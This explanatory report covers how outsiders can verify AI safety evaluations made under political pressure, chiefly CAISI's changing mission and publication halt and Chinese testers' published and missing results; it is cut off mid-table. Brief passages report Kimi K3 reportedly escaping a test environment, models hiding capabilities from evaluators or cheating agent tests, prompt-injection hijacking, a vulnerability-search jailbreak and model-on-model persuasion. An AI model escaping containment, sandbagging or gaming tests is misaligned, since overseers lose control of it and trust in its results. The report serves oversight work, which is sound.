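# Verifying AI safety research and evaluations produced under political constraint

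## What makes safety work politically constrained, and what does it mean to verify it?

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US government office for testing new AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI kept testing models for the government's own use, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

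Several governments now run or fund bodies that examine advanced AI systems. Much of their work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a user can make it do, such as breaking into a computer network. Some of these bodies also investigate AI incidents or fund safety research. Companies, other governments and researchers use the results but mostly cannot see how they were produced. In a constrained institution, a political authority can change or block the questions, staff, findings or publications, which makes the work harder to trust. Verifying that work means finding out, from outside the institution, which of its claims are sound and what it left out.

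CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government's main office for the most capable models. Neither has direct regulatory powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the official AI safety governance framework under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry.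 Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institution, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes.

### Where politics can act

A political authority can influence five parts of safety work: the questions asked, the people who do the work, their access to models and data, the findings, and the release of those findings.

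Political constraint can shape which questions safety researchers study. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration directed CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, quoted the directive in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. It is reasonable to test for such alignment, but an office under that order will learn a good deal about political slant in Chinese models and little about slant in American ones, however honestly it runs each test. Wang (2026) makes a similar point about Beijing in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, noting that officials there count ideological control and regime security as core parts of "AI safety".

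Dismissing staff may make those who remain careful about what they write, even though it doesn't change any test result. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, four days after he took over CAISI. Transformer attributes the move partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

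A tester also needs access to the model. According to Transformer, when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have run its own test days before the model went offline. Outside testers who depended on the developer's service could not do the same. Data can be just as hard to get. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, US agencies are to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, described these terms in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

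Interference with findings is harder to document, because an official can change "the safeguards failed" to "the safeguards could improve" without altering any number in the report. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, two former officials described a request that CAISI staff report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry, while others expected the closer tie to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The critics' fear is not evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

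The June order restricted the release of results. Before it, publication was normal. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and reported that it was the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. Publication did not stop entirely after the order. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on 23 July 2026. Selective release means publishing some results and withholding others because of their content. It can do more damage than a general silence because readers have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

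The five points are difficult to tell apart from outside. Khanna cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The centre may have dropped the test, cut the passage, or held back the results, and the published evaluations would have the same omission in each case.

The definition also covers what an authority *can* do, so almost every government laboratory counts as constrained, including UK AISI. We can therefore infer little about a particular report from the label. Evidence of actual interference matters far more, as do the consequences of objecting to it. Budd and Khanna, from opposite parties, could both complain in public. In China, Wang writes, authorities deleted the posts of Lao Dongyan, a law professor who had warned about state surveillance, and suspended her account, although people there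 do publicly raise worries about job losses and scams. Wang is a human rights advocate making an argument about public debate. Her essay is a reason to look closely at what Chinese laboratories publish, but it can't show that a given Chinese test result is wrong.

### Commercial interest, secrecy and error

Companies have their own reasons, apart from political pressure, to publish misleading reports or withhold results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found them for 31, or 3.6%, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis warned against assuming that models without published results were never tested. A missing result also doesn't show who wanted it withheld, since a company can hide a bad score to protect its sales without any official asking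 it to.

Some secrecy is legitimate. A test should stay closed if it would teach readers to make a weapon, or if it stops working once developers have seen it. Both concerns apply to DualChem, which the data company Scale AI built with CAISI and which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the company is withholding the data because models learn tests that circulate widely. But the overall results are public. Across roughly 30 models, accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%.

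That secrecy is narrow, and a reader can see where it begins and ends. By contrast, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but kept the whole document secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) recounts. Parts of it may well be sensitive, but outsiders can't check whether a test followed a framework they can't read. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, objected on similar grounds to the standards the administration uses to judge a model's risk to national security.

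Evaluations can also go wrong by accident. A Security, an Israeli cybersecurity firm, compared how well Chinese and American models found planted flaws in web applications. Its early runs of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went through a hosting provider with heavy "fallback", meaning that requests often went to a substitute route. The firm fixed the route before the runs it reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Had nobody noticed the problem, the scores might have reflected a different set-up from the one the firm intended to test.

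A single report can have all four problems. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a Chinese model with American ones, and CAISI, the US partner, answers to an administration that wants American models to lead. The American developers have a commercial stake in the ranking. Some of the tests are private. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single set of 41 tasks, which leaves it more exposed to chance. Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models in the comparison are unnamed. Any of the four problems, or simply a drafting choice, could explain the omission. The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. More runs will reduce chance error, for example, but they won't recover a result that an official has withheld.

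### How testers make an evaluation

The Kimi K3 assessment is also a good place to see the parts of an evaluation, each of which can move the result.

Testers evaluate a particular version of a model, run in a particular way. The model's name doesn't identify either, because a developer can update a model without renaming it and two hosting services can run it differently. The set-up also includes safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to reduce refusals and measure the most those models could do. Members of the public use the same models with the safeguards on.

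An evaluation also includes prompts, which are the written instructions that set the task, and tools, such as a program that lets the model type commands into a computer. A model that can only write text may fail at a job that it would finish with a command line. The task may be a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) or a simulation. The two institutes used one of each. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and a model earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to taking control. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

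Testers then decide how many attempts to allow and how long each may run. On the simulated network Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Last comes scoring. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also completed the entire attack once. "Gets about halfway" and "can take over a company network on its own" are both fair descriptions of the same ten runs, and a press office could choose either without printing a false word. (The institutes reported both.)

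If Kimi K3's true chance of success is one in ten, a second batch of ten attempts would contain no successes about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A rerun with zero successes would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had cheated.

Testers may also merge many scores into one. The two institutes used an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together. On their scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance. A checker needs the task-by-task results because the merged score can change with the choice of tasks.

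### What each kind of report claims

An evaluation supports only a claim about how often a particular model, in a particular setup, did a particular thing. An incident report makes a claim about what happened in the past, in what order and why. Khanna's letter refers to one such incident, in which Kimi K3 reportedly escaped a testing environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. A checker can test whether the model is capable of such an escape but can't rerun the incident itself, so they have to rely on logs and witnesses to establish what happened.

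A research paper usually claims something more general, for example that a training method makes models refuse dangerous requests more reliably, and one model's score can't establish that. Political documents can easily switch between the two kinds of claim. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists among its findings that their behaviour and security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This general claim is hard to check, since a clean result on an ordinary evaluation would not count against it. The report also has a classified annex, which public readers can't assess.

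### Four questions for a checker

The evidence that an institution ran a test as stated lies in its logs, model versions, settings and dates. The version of the report matters too. NIST published its page on Kimi K3 on 23 July and changed it on 12 August, so a careful checker would want both texts. Cryptographic methods can help show whether someone altered a file in between.

Outsiders can check whether a result recurs by reproducing or replicating it. Reproduction means running the same test again with the original materials. Outsiders with enough hardware could attempt this for the ExploitBench result, because ExploitBench is public and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Replication means testing the same claim with new materials or by another method. UK AISI planned something close to this. Once the weights were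 out, it would test Kimi K3 on its own narrow cyber tasks, which test single skills at four levels of difficulty, and on its simulated networks. Reproduction is good at catching slips and invented numbers, but it repeats any flaw in the test, so replication is stronger evidence for the broader claim.

*Does the test measure what the institution claims?* The simulated network in UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders included a path for the attacker to find. The two institutes therefore limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems. A headline about "hacking power" goes much further. In A Security's test, two Chinese models matched or beat five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. This result doesn't refute the Kimi K3 assessment,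 because the models, targets and tools were all different, but it suggests that neither test can support a claim as broad as "Chinese models lag at hacking." Models may also recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can change how they behave. According to Arab 48, TC260's framework similarly warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide what they can do.

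*Did the institution publish everything relevant?* Suppose an institute runs the same network attack with six models, three domestic and three foreign, and all six succeed. It publishes only the three foreign results, with full logs. Outsiders confirm the settings, reproduce the successes and agree that the network fairly represents a real one. Readers still conclude that the foreign models are the dangerous ones. The outsiders' checks cover only what the institute published, so they would not reveal the omission. Detecting it requires a list of the planned tests from before anyone knew the results, access to the institute's files, or a source inside the institute.

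Some gaps in evaluations are visible to readers. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They ran the American models with system-level safeguards off, so their assessment has no comparable figure for the American safeguards. Readers can notice this only because the two institutes disclosed the setting.

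## What has political control done to US government evaluations?

Between June 2025 and November 2026, US officials rewrote CAISI's mission, removed a director, took down an announcement about its testing agreements and, according to unnamed sources, told it to stop publishing model assessments. Nobody has yet documented an official changing a result. Some kinds of CAISI's work stopped while others continued, so its publication record is more mixed than press summaries suggest.

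### A new mission

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, according to notes that NIST added to the institute's older pages. The current mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes the centre the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. Staff are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

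In a March 2026 slide deck, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas, none of which contains the word "safety": spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries.

These constraints limit the questions CAISI asks, and they are fairly ordinary, since any new government may redirect an agency. They have still affected what CAISI has published. On NIST's list of the centre's news as of 4 June 2026, the only tests devoted to American models are joint ones with UK AISI from before the renaming. Every model assessment known to have been published under the CAISI name is of a Chinese model, with American models used for comparison. This is partly because the AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. American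 developers also share unreleased models voluntarily, and they would have less reason to do so if CAISI published every weakness it found.

The results came with political framing from the start. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, quotes Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. That supports the first remark reasonably well, but the second is a policy view that benchmarks can't establish.

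Officials were also slow to release results long before June 2026. In a first-hand account in Just Security, a former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy wrote that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not make up their minds. A later result could therefore fail to appear even if no one objects to its findings.

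### A dismissed director and a deleted page

The removal of Collin Burns in April 2026 is undisputed and is the clearest constraint on staff. Its link to the administration's feud with Anthropic is less certain, because the officials who made that connection in a *Wall Street Journal* story, carried by the Hindustan Times, are unnamed.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced on its website that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI new models to test for security flaws before the public could use them. By the afternoon of 11 May the page showed an error message, and the link later redirected to CAISI's site. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) gives no reason for the deletion, and neither the department nor the White House answered Reuters' questions at the time. Unnamed people told the *Journal* that the White House had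 ordered CAISI to take the announcement down until the executive order was ready.

If that is right, the deletion may have been about timing. Deleting an announcement doesn't cancel the agreement it describes, and none of these accounts reports that a company withdrew. A July report offers some evidence that CAISI kept its access to American models in general. For that report, CAISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. But Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with the centre since the Biden administration, so their continued cooperation doesn't show whether the newer agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI survived.

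### The June order and the instruction to stop

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) summarizes its main terms. Developers may voluntarily submit a frontier model for review up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to develop a classified benchmarking process to determine which models the order covers and to assess them. They must consult the White House and other agencies. The summary does not list the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, among the leading agencies.

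The order therefore affects access as well as release. It creates a second route for companies to bring models to the government, through agencies whose work is normally secret. Some officials complained to the *Journal* that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

Within days, according to the same story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the order was being implemented. On this account, the halt was temporary but had no end date. The sources are all unnamed, and no written instruction has become public. In the statement the story quotes, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Transformer repeated the claim in July as settled fact without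 adding a document or a named witness.

The officials in the *Journal* story mostly describe a struggle over who controls testing. Some of them took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over it, and others resented his growing influence. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, worried that heavy-handed testing by any agency would slow the release of new models. None of these people is reported to have wanted to suppress a particular result, but a fight over who runs the testing can still keep results from the public.

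### What CAISI published after the halt

CAISI published two more assessments in July, both of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, and a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July.

This is hard to reconcile with a complete ban. Officials may have lifted the instruction, made exceptions to it, or meant it to cover only some models, and it is unclear from the published accounts which of these happened. Officials could have released results selectively if they approved each exception after seeing the results, but not if they simply exempted models that were already public, because publication would not have depended on the results.

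The GLM-5.2 assessment seems unlikely to be a product of political pressure. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It also describes GLM-5.2 as more resistant than other open-weight models to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to divert the model from its user's task. NIST's page on the assessment includes no statement from a politician. The report also names the American models in its comparison, whereas the Kimi K3 assessment, six days later, left the best American models unnamed.

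The report's cover is dated 8 July, when CAISI finished the assessment, but a passage on Z.ai's finances gives the company's market value "as of July 17, 2026". Somebody therefore edited the text in the nine days between completion and release. Updating a market value is harmless, and there is no sign that anyone changed a result. Still, because the text changed after the date on the cover, a careful checker would ask for the 8 July version.

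CAISI seems to have published no model assessment after Kimi K3, at least until late November. On 15 November, NIST's list of AI news had nothing later than Kimi K3, but it omitted GLM-5.2. On 24 November, the newest item on CAISI's home page was GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was missing. This evidence is decent but imperfect, because each page omitted a published assessment and could be missing others.

A four-month gap between assessments isn't unusual for CAISI. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, with no known assessment in between. The later gap looks worse because of the reported instruction and because AI companies were disclosing their models' part in cyberattacks that same year.

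Guidance on how to test continued throughout. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft on making test results valid and reproducible, which CAISI had put out for comment before June. CAISI had also run a research blog. A December 2025 post on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers how models cheat on tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

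On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 24 November, NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

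The October document also offers some evidence about non-public testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST described the document as drawing on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards. Earlier reports that CAISI was still testing relied on unnamed sources.

Other parts of NIST also kept publishing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) covers an August draft on how organizations can design their own tests. The notice does not attribute the draft to CAISI, so it is weak evidence about the constraint on the centre.

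| Kind of output | June 2025 to early June 2026 | Early June to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July; none known afterwards |
| Results on censorship and propaganda | Present in the DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 | Absent from both July assessments |
| Assessments devoted to American models | None known | None known |
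| Announcements of testing agreements | Google, Microsoft and xAI, posted on 5 May and gone by 11 May | None known |
| Guidance and draft practices | Draft on benchmark evaluations, among others | Incident practices in October; draft on uplift in November |

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That fits the record since late July if "research" means assessments of particular models, but it is too broad if it includes guidance, since CAISI had helped to issue the incident practices three weeks earlier. Guidance and assessments don't replace each other, though. A guide to measuring uplift helps a laboratory design a test, but it doesn't show the public how a given model performed.

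### The missing censorship results

In the September 2025 evaluation's test of political content, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Neither July assessment has a comparable result, and Khanna complained about this omission in August.

UK AISI and CAISI wrote that they ran only a selection of cyber evaluations on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. The GLM-5.2 report's stated scope covers capabilities, security and safeguards, but not political content. Hosting can't explain that omission, because CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it could presumably have asked the model anything.

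Khanna called this a "refusal to publish findings" in *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His phrase implies that CAISI ran the test and withheld the results, which nobody has shown. A small staff with little time could have left the test out for nonpolitical reasons.

There isn't enough evidence to blame the June instruction for this omission. The test was included in September 2025 and missing in July 2026, and someone could have decided to drop it at any point in between. The administration had also specifically asked for this kind of test in its Action Plan, so leaving it out went against its stated wishes. A White House eager to embarrass Chinese developers would have wanted the results published.

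### Closer to the White House

Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns, left in July. The Associated Press reported that he resigned, while Khanna cited press reports that the White House had ousted both him and Burns. Neither account gives a reason, so his exit is weaker evidence of political interference than the dismissal of Burns. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

In the autumn an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents whose wording isn't set by statute. CAISI's new name and the titles of its guidance followed this usage. The order directly restricts how NIST staff write. It doesn't change the measurements, but it complicates searches, because someone looking for federal work on "AI uplift" may miss a draft about "SI-driven uplift". The draft's number, SP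 2400-801, also belongs to a different series from the earlier AI 800-2.

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how it divides the work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He and Cairncross run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The task force has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

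So the official who reportedly halted CAISI's assessments now helps to run part of the new structure, and warnings about dangerous model behaviour will go into a system that a defence official is building. The Force's formal relation to CAISI is unclear. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* doesn't say which White House office CAISI staff were reportedly asked to report to. It also discusses the Force but doesn't link it to that request, so any connection between them is speculation.

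An informal reporting line constrains staff because it changes whom they answer to. The two former officials who described the request asked for anonymity to protect current employees from repercussions. Their concern is evidence that people expect punishment for talking, but not that anyone has been punished.

### The case for secrecy and closeness

Security officials have a serious argument for keeping some evaluation details private. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system can serve as a manual, and attackers can use even a ranking to choose a model. In June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after Amazon reportedly discovered a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. If CAISI had found the jailbreak first, keeping the details private until Anthropic had fixed the problem would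 have been ordinary good practice.

The same episode also shows a drawback of secrecy. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave an attacker no more help than other public models did, but the government thought it serious enough to restrict two models. Publishing a CAISI assessment once the flaw was fixed could have helped outsiders judge who was right.

A centre that reports to the White House might also have more influence there. Nobody in government or industry is legally required to listen to CAISI, and Transformer concluded that its tests had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. By early July, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Transformer, CAISI and the NSA were expected to play a "crucial role" in setting release standards.

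It might also get more money. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. (Transformer's smaller gap, almost six times, comes from counting a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years.)

Britain's example partly supports this view. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. On paper, that is at least as close to political power as anything reported about CAISI. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI in their model documentation with finding several vulnerabilities, and listed none from CAISI. Evidently a testing body can be close to government and still do useful work that outsiders can see. One difference is that Leung's two jobs are public knowledge, so readers can take them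 into account, whereas CAISI's reported arrangement is informal and the office involved is unnamed.

Several sources have praised CAISI and its staff. Transformer wrote that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from a free-market think tank, judged that the centre has the right focus but too little capacity. Chris Lehane of OpenAI called it capable of sophisticated testing, although OpenAI has an interest in which agency examines its models. This praise is a reason to trust the measurements CAISI publishes, but good staff can't make up for someone else's decision to withhold the rest.

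### Telling classification from suppression

Outsiders can't yet tell whether the June halt protected dangerous information or mainly kept results from the public. Several pieces of evidence would help, and most wouldn't require the government to reveal a secret.

Whether security justifies withholding a CAISI result depends on what the result contains. Working exploit code should be protected. A finding that a model repeats party propaganda doesn't help an attacker, and CAISI published such a finding in 2025. Security would be a poor reason to withhold any similar results it may have for GLM-5.2 or other models. Overall cyber scores are less clear-cut. The July assessments included them for Chinese models and the American models they were compared with, so the government evidently doesn't consider every cyber score too dangerous to publish. It might still have good reason to withhold the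 score of an unreleased model.

A list of completed tests would be even more informative. It could give each test's model, subject and date without the results. If CAISI had finished eight assessments since June, four of Chinese models and four of American ones, but had released only two of the Chinese ones, readers could see from the list that six were unreleased and ask why. If CAISI had completed only the two it released, the complaint would be about a lack of testing. The public record currently looks the same in both cases.

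Who decided whether to publish, and when, would also matter. An order to stop all publication, issued before the results are in, can't be aimed at an embarrassing result, but a later decision or an exception to a general ban can be. Dated instructions that name the responsible official and give the reason for each decision would let an inspector with security clearance tell these cases apart. CAISI's mission statement assigns the centre "unclassified evaluations", so although this work isn't automatically public, officials who withhold it need some reason other than its classification.

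The reported instruction was to last while the June order was being implemented. The White House finished the order's voluntary testing framework in August, though other parts of the order may have taken longer. Once those are complete, that justification will no longer apply, and continued silence about new models would need another one.

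## What do Chinese institutions test, publish and leave out?

Chinese institutions test for many of the dangers that CAISI and UK AISI look for, and several publish bad results for Chinese models. But the main government-linked tester rarely says which model did badly, and developers publish no safety results for most of their models. Under Chinese rules, safety also includes political obedience, so a high safety score may partly reflect censorship.

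### Who does the work, and for whom

CAICT comes closest to a national testing centre. It has evaluated other organizations' AI systems since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutions. It also manages an industry alliance that helps bring companies into its tests. The survey suggests that companies take part largely so they can show customers a good score. CAICT answers to the industry ministry and needs the cooperation of the companies it grades.

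Shanghai AI Laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical advances, although its director, Zhou Bowen, has spoken publicly about the danger of losing control of AI.

The Cyberspace Administration, which supervises TC260, sits directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, according to the China Media Project, a research group. This helps explain why TC260's standards cover political speech as well as technical hazards.

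CnAISDA has published no test results of its own. It doesn't appear to be set up to test models, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Some of its members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models. In 2025 the network had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. An official from China's economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it, but its exact relationship to the government remains unclear.

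Concordia AI, which works from Beijing and Singapore, calls itself an "independent social enterprise" in Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and is not a state body. It wrote that framework with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, and an earlier one with Shanghai AI Laboratory. These partnerships probably give Concordia AI useful access, but a harsh report could damage them.

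### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT released the first results from its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The tests covered familiar subjects such as gender bias and violent content, along with "public order and morality". They also covered hostility to humans and power-seeking, which are closer to concerns about loss of control.

English-language accounts differ on what the power test measured. *Abandoned?*, from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, ChinAI, calls it "appeal for power", while *Chinese AISI Counterparts* calls it "appeals for rights". Requests for fair treatment from a model are a different concern from a desire for control, and a reader would need the original questions to know which CAICT tested.

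CAICT then published results every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024 it tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against attacks such as hidden instructions. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. Ding concluded that the benchmark's scope had shrunk.

He later withdrew that conclusion because he had missed the detailed assessments CAICT released in July 2025, which covered how safely 15 models handle coding work. Nine of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from the GLM family and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. These are unflattering results for three of the country's leading developers. His mistake also shows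 the risk of inferring from abroad what Chinese institutions have stopped testing, since one update had narrowed but the wider programme had not.

Other CAICT findings from 2025 are also unfavourable. All fifteen models in its hallucination test had rates above 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT also reported that attacks raised one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200%, which means the rate tripled. ChinAI's quotation of this finding does not include the model's name or the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 3% would be much less alarming than one from 20% to 60%.

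Most of CAICT's published results are similarly anonymous. Exceptions include a joint test with the technology company Ant Group that names DeepSeek R1. An anonymous score is almost impossible to check, even when the model is open-weight, because outsiders don't know which model to download.

The test items are another obstacle. Ding has described some of the 2024 questions, but none of these three issues of ChinAI mentions a public copy of the full set. Shanghai AI Laboratory did make Flames, a test of models' values that it built with Fudan University, public in 2023. But by mid-2025 its public page had not been updated for about a year and a half, and developers can train their models on a public test.

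For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicize the results. The topics included coding safety, AI on smartphones and how far AI systems can write code on their own.

Companies that expect a bad grade can choose not to register, which can skew the results before testing begins. If 20 companies registered and all 20 earned certificates, readers would still learn nothing about the rest of the industry. If CAICT published the list of registrants before testing, readers could at least see whether any had dropped out.

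### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

Shanghai AI Lab publishes more detail and names the models it tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its first report on the most advanced models, covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It placed every model in a green or yellow zone and found that none had crossed a red line.

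Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas, all except biological and chemical risks and collusion. It lists 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. Testing stopped on 31 January 2026, so the results predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Their cyber test has 32 simulated environments of four kinds. In 17 of them, the model attacks a single machine with a known flaw. Seven are networks, most of which mix vulnerable machines with harmless ones, and five require the model to break into one machine in order to reach the next. In the last three, a firewall protects the target. A model has five attempts at each challenge and passes if any attempt succeeds. With A, B, C and D as the shares passed in each group, in that order, the overall score is

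0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D.

The persuasion tests measured how often a model could change another model's opinion or vote. In every column of this table, a higher figure means more risk.

| Model and developer | Cyberattack score (0 to 1) | Shifted an opinion | Changed a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | 0.335 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI | 0.280 | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-max, Alibaba | 0.190 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
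| Doubao-seed-1-8, ByteDance | 0.170 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| GLM-4.7, Z.ai | 0.166 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, Google | 0.161 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
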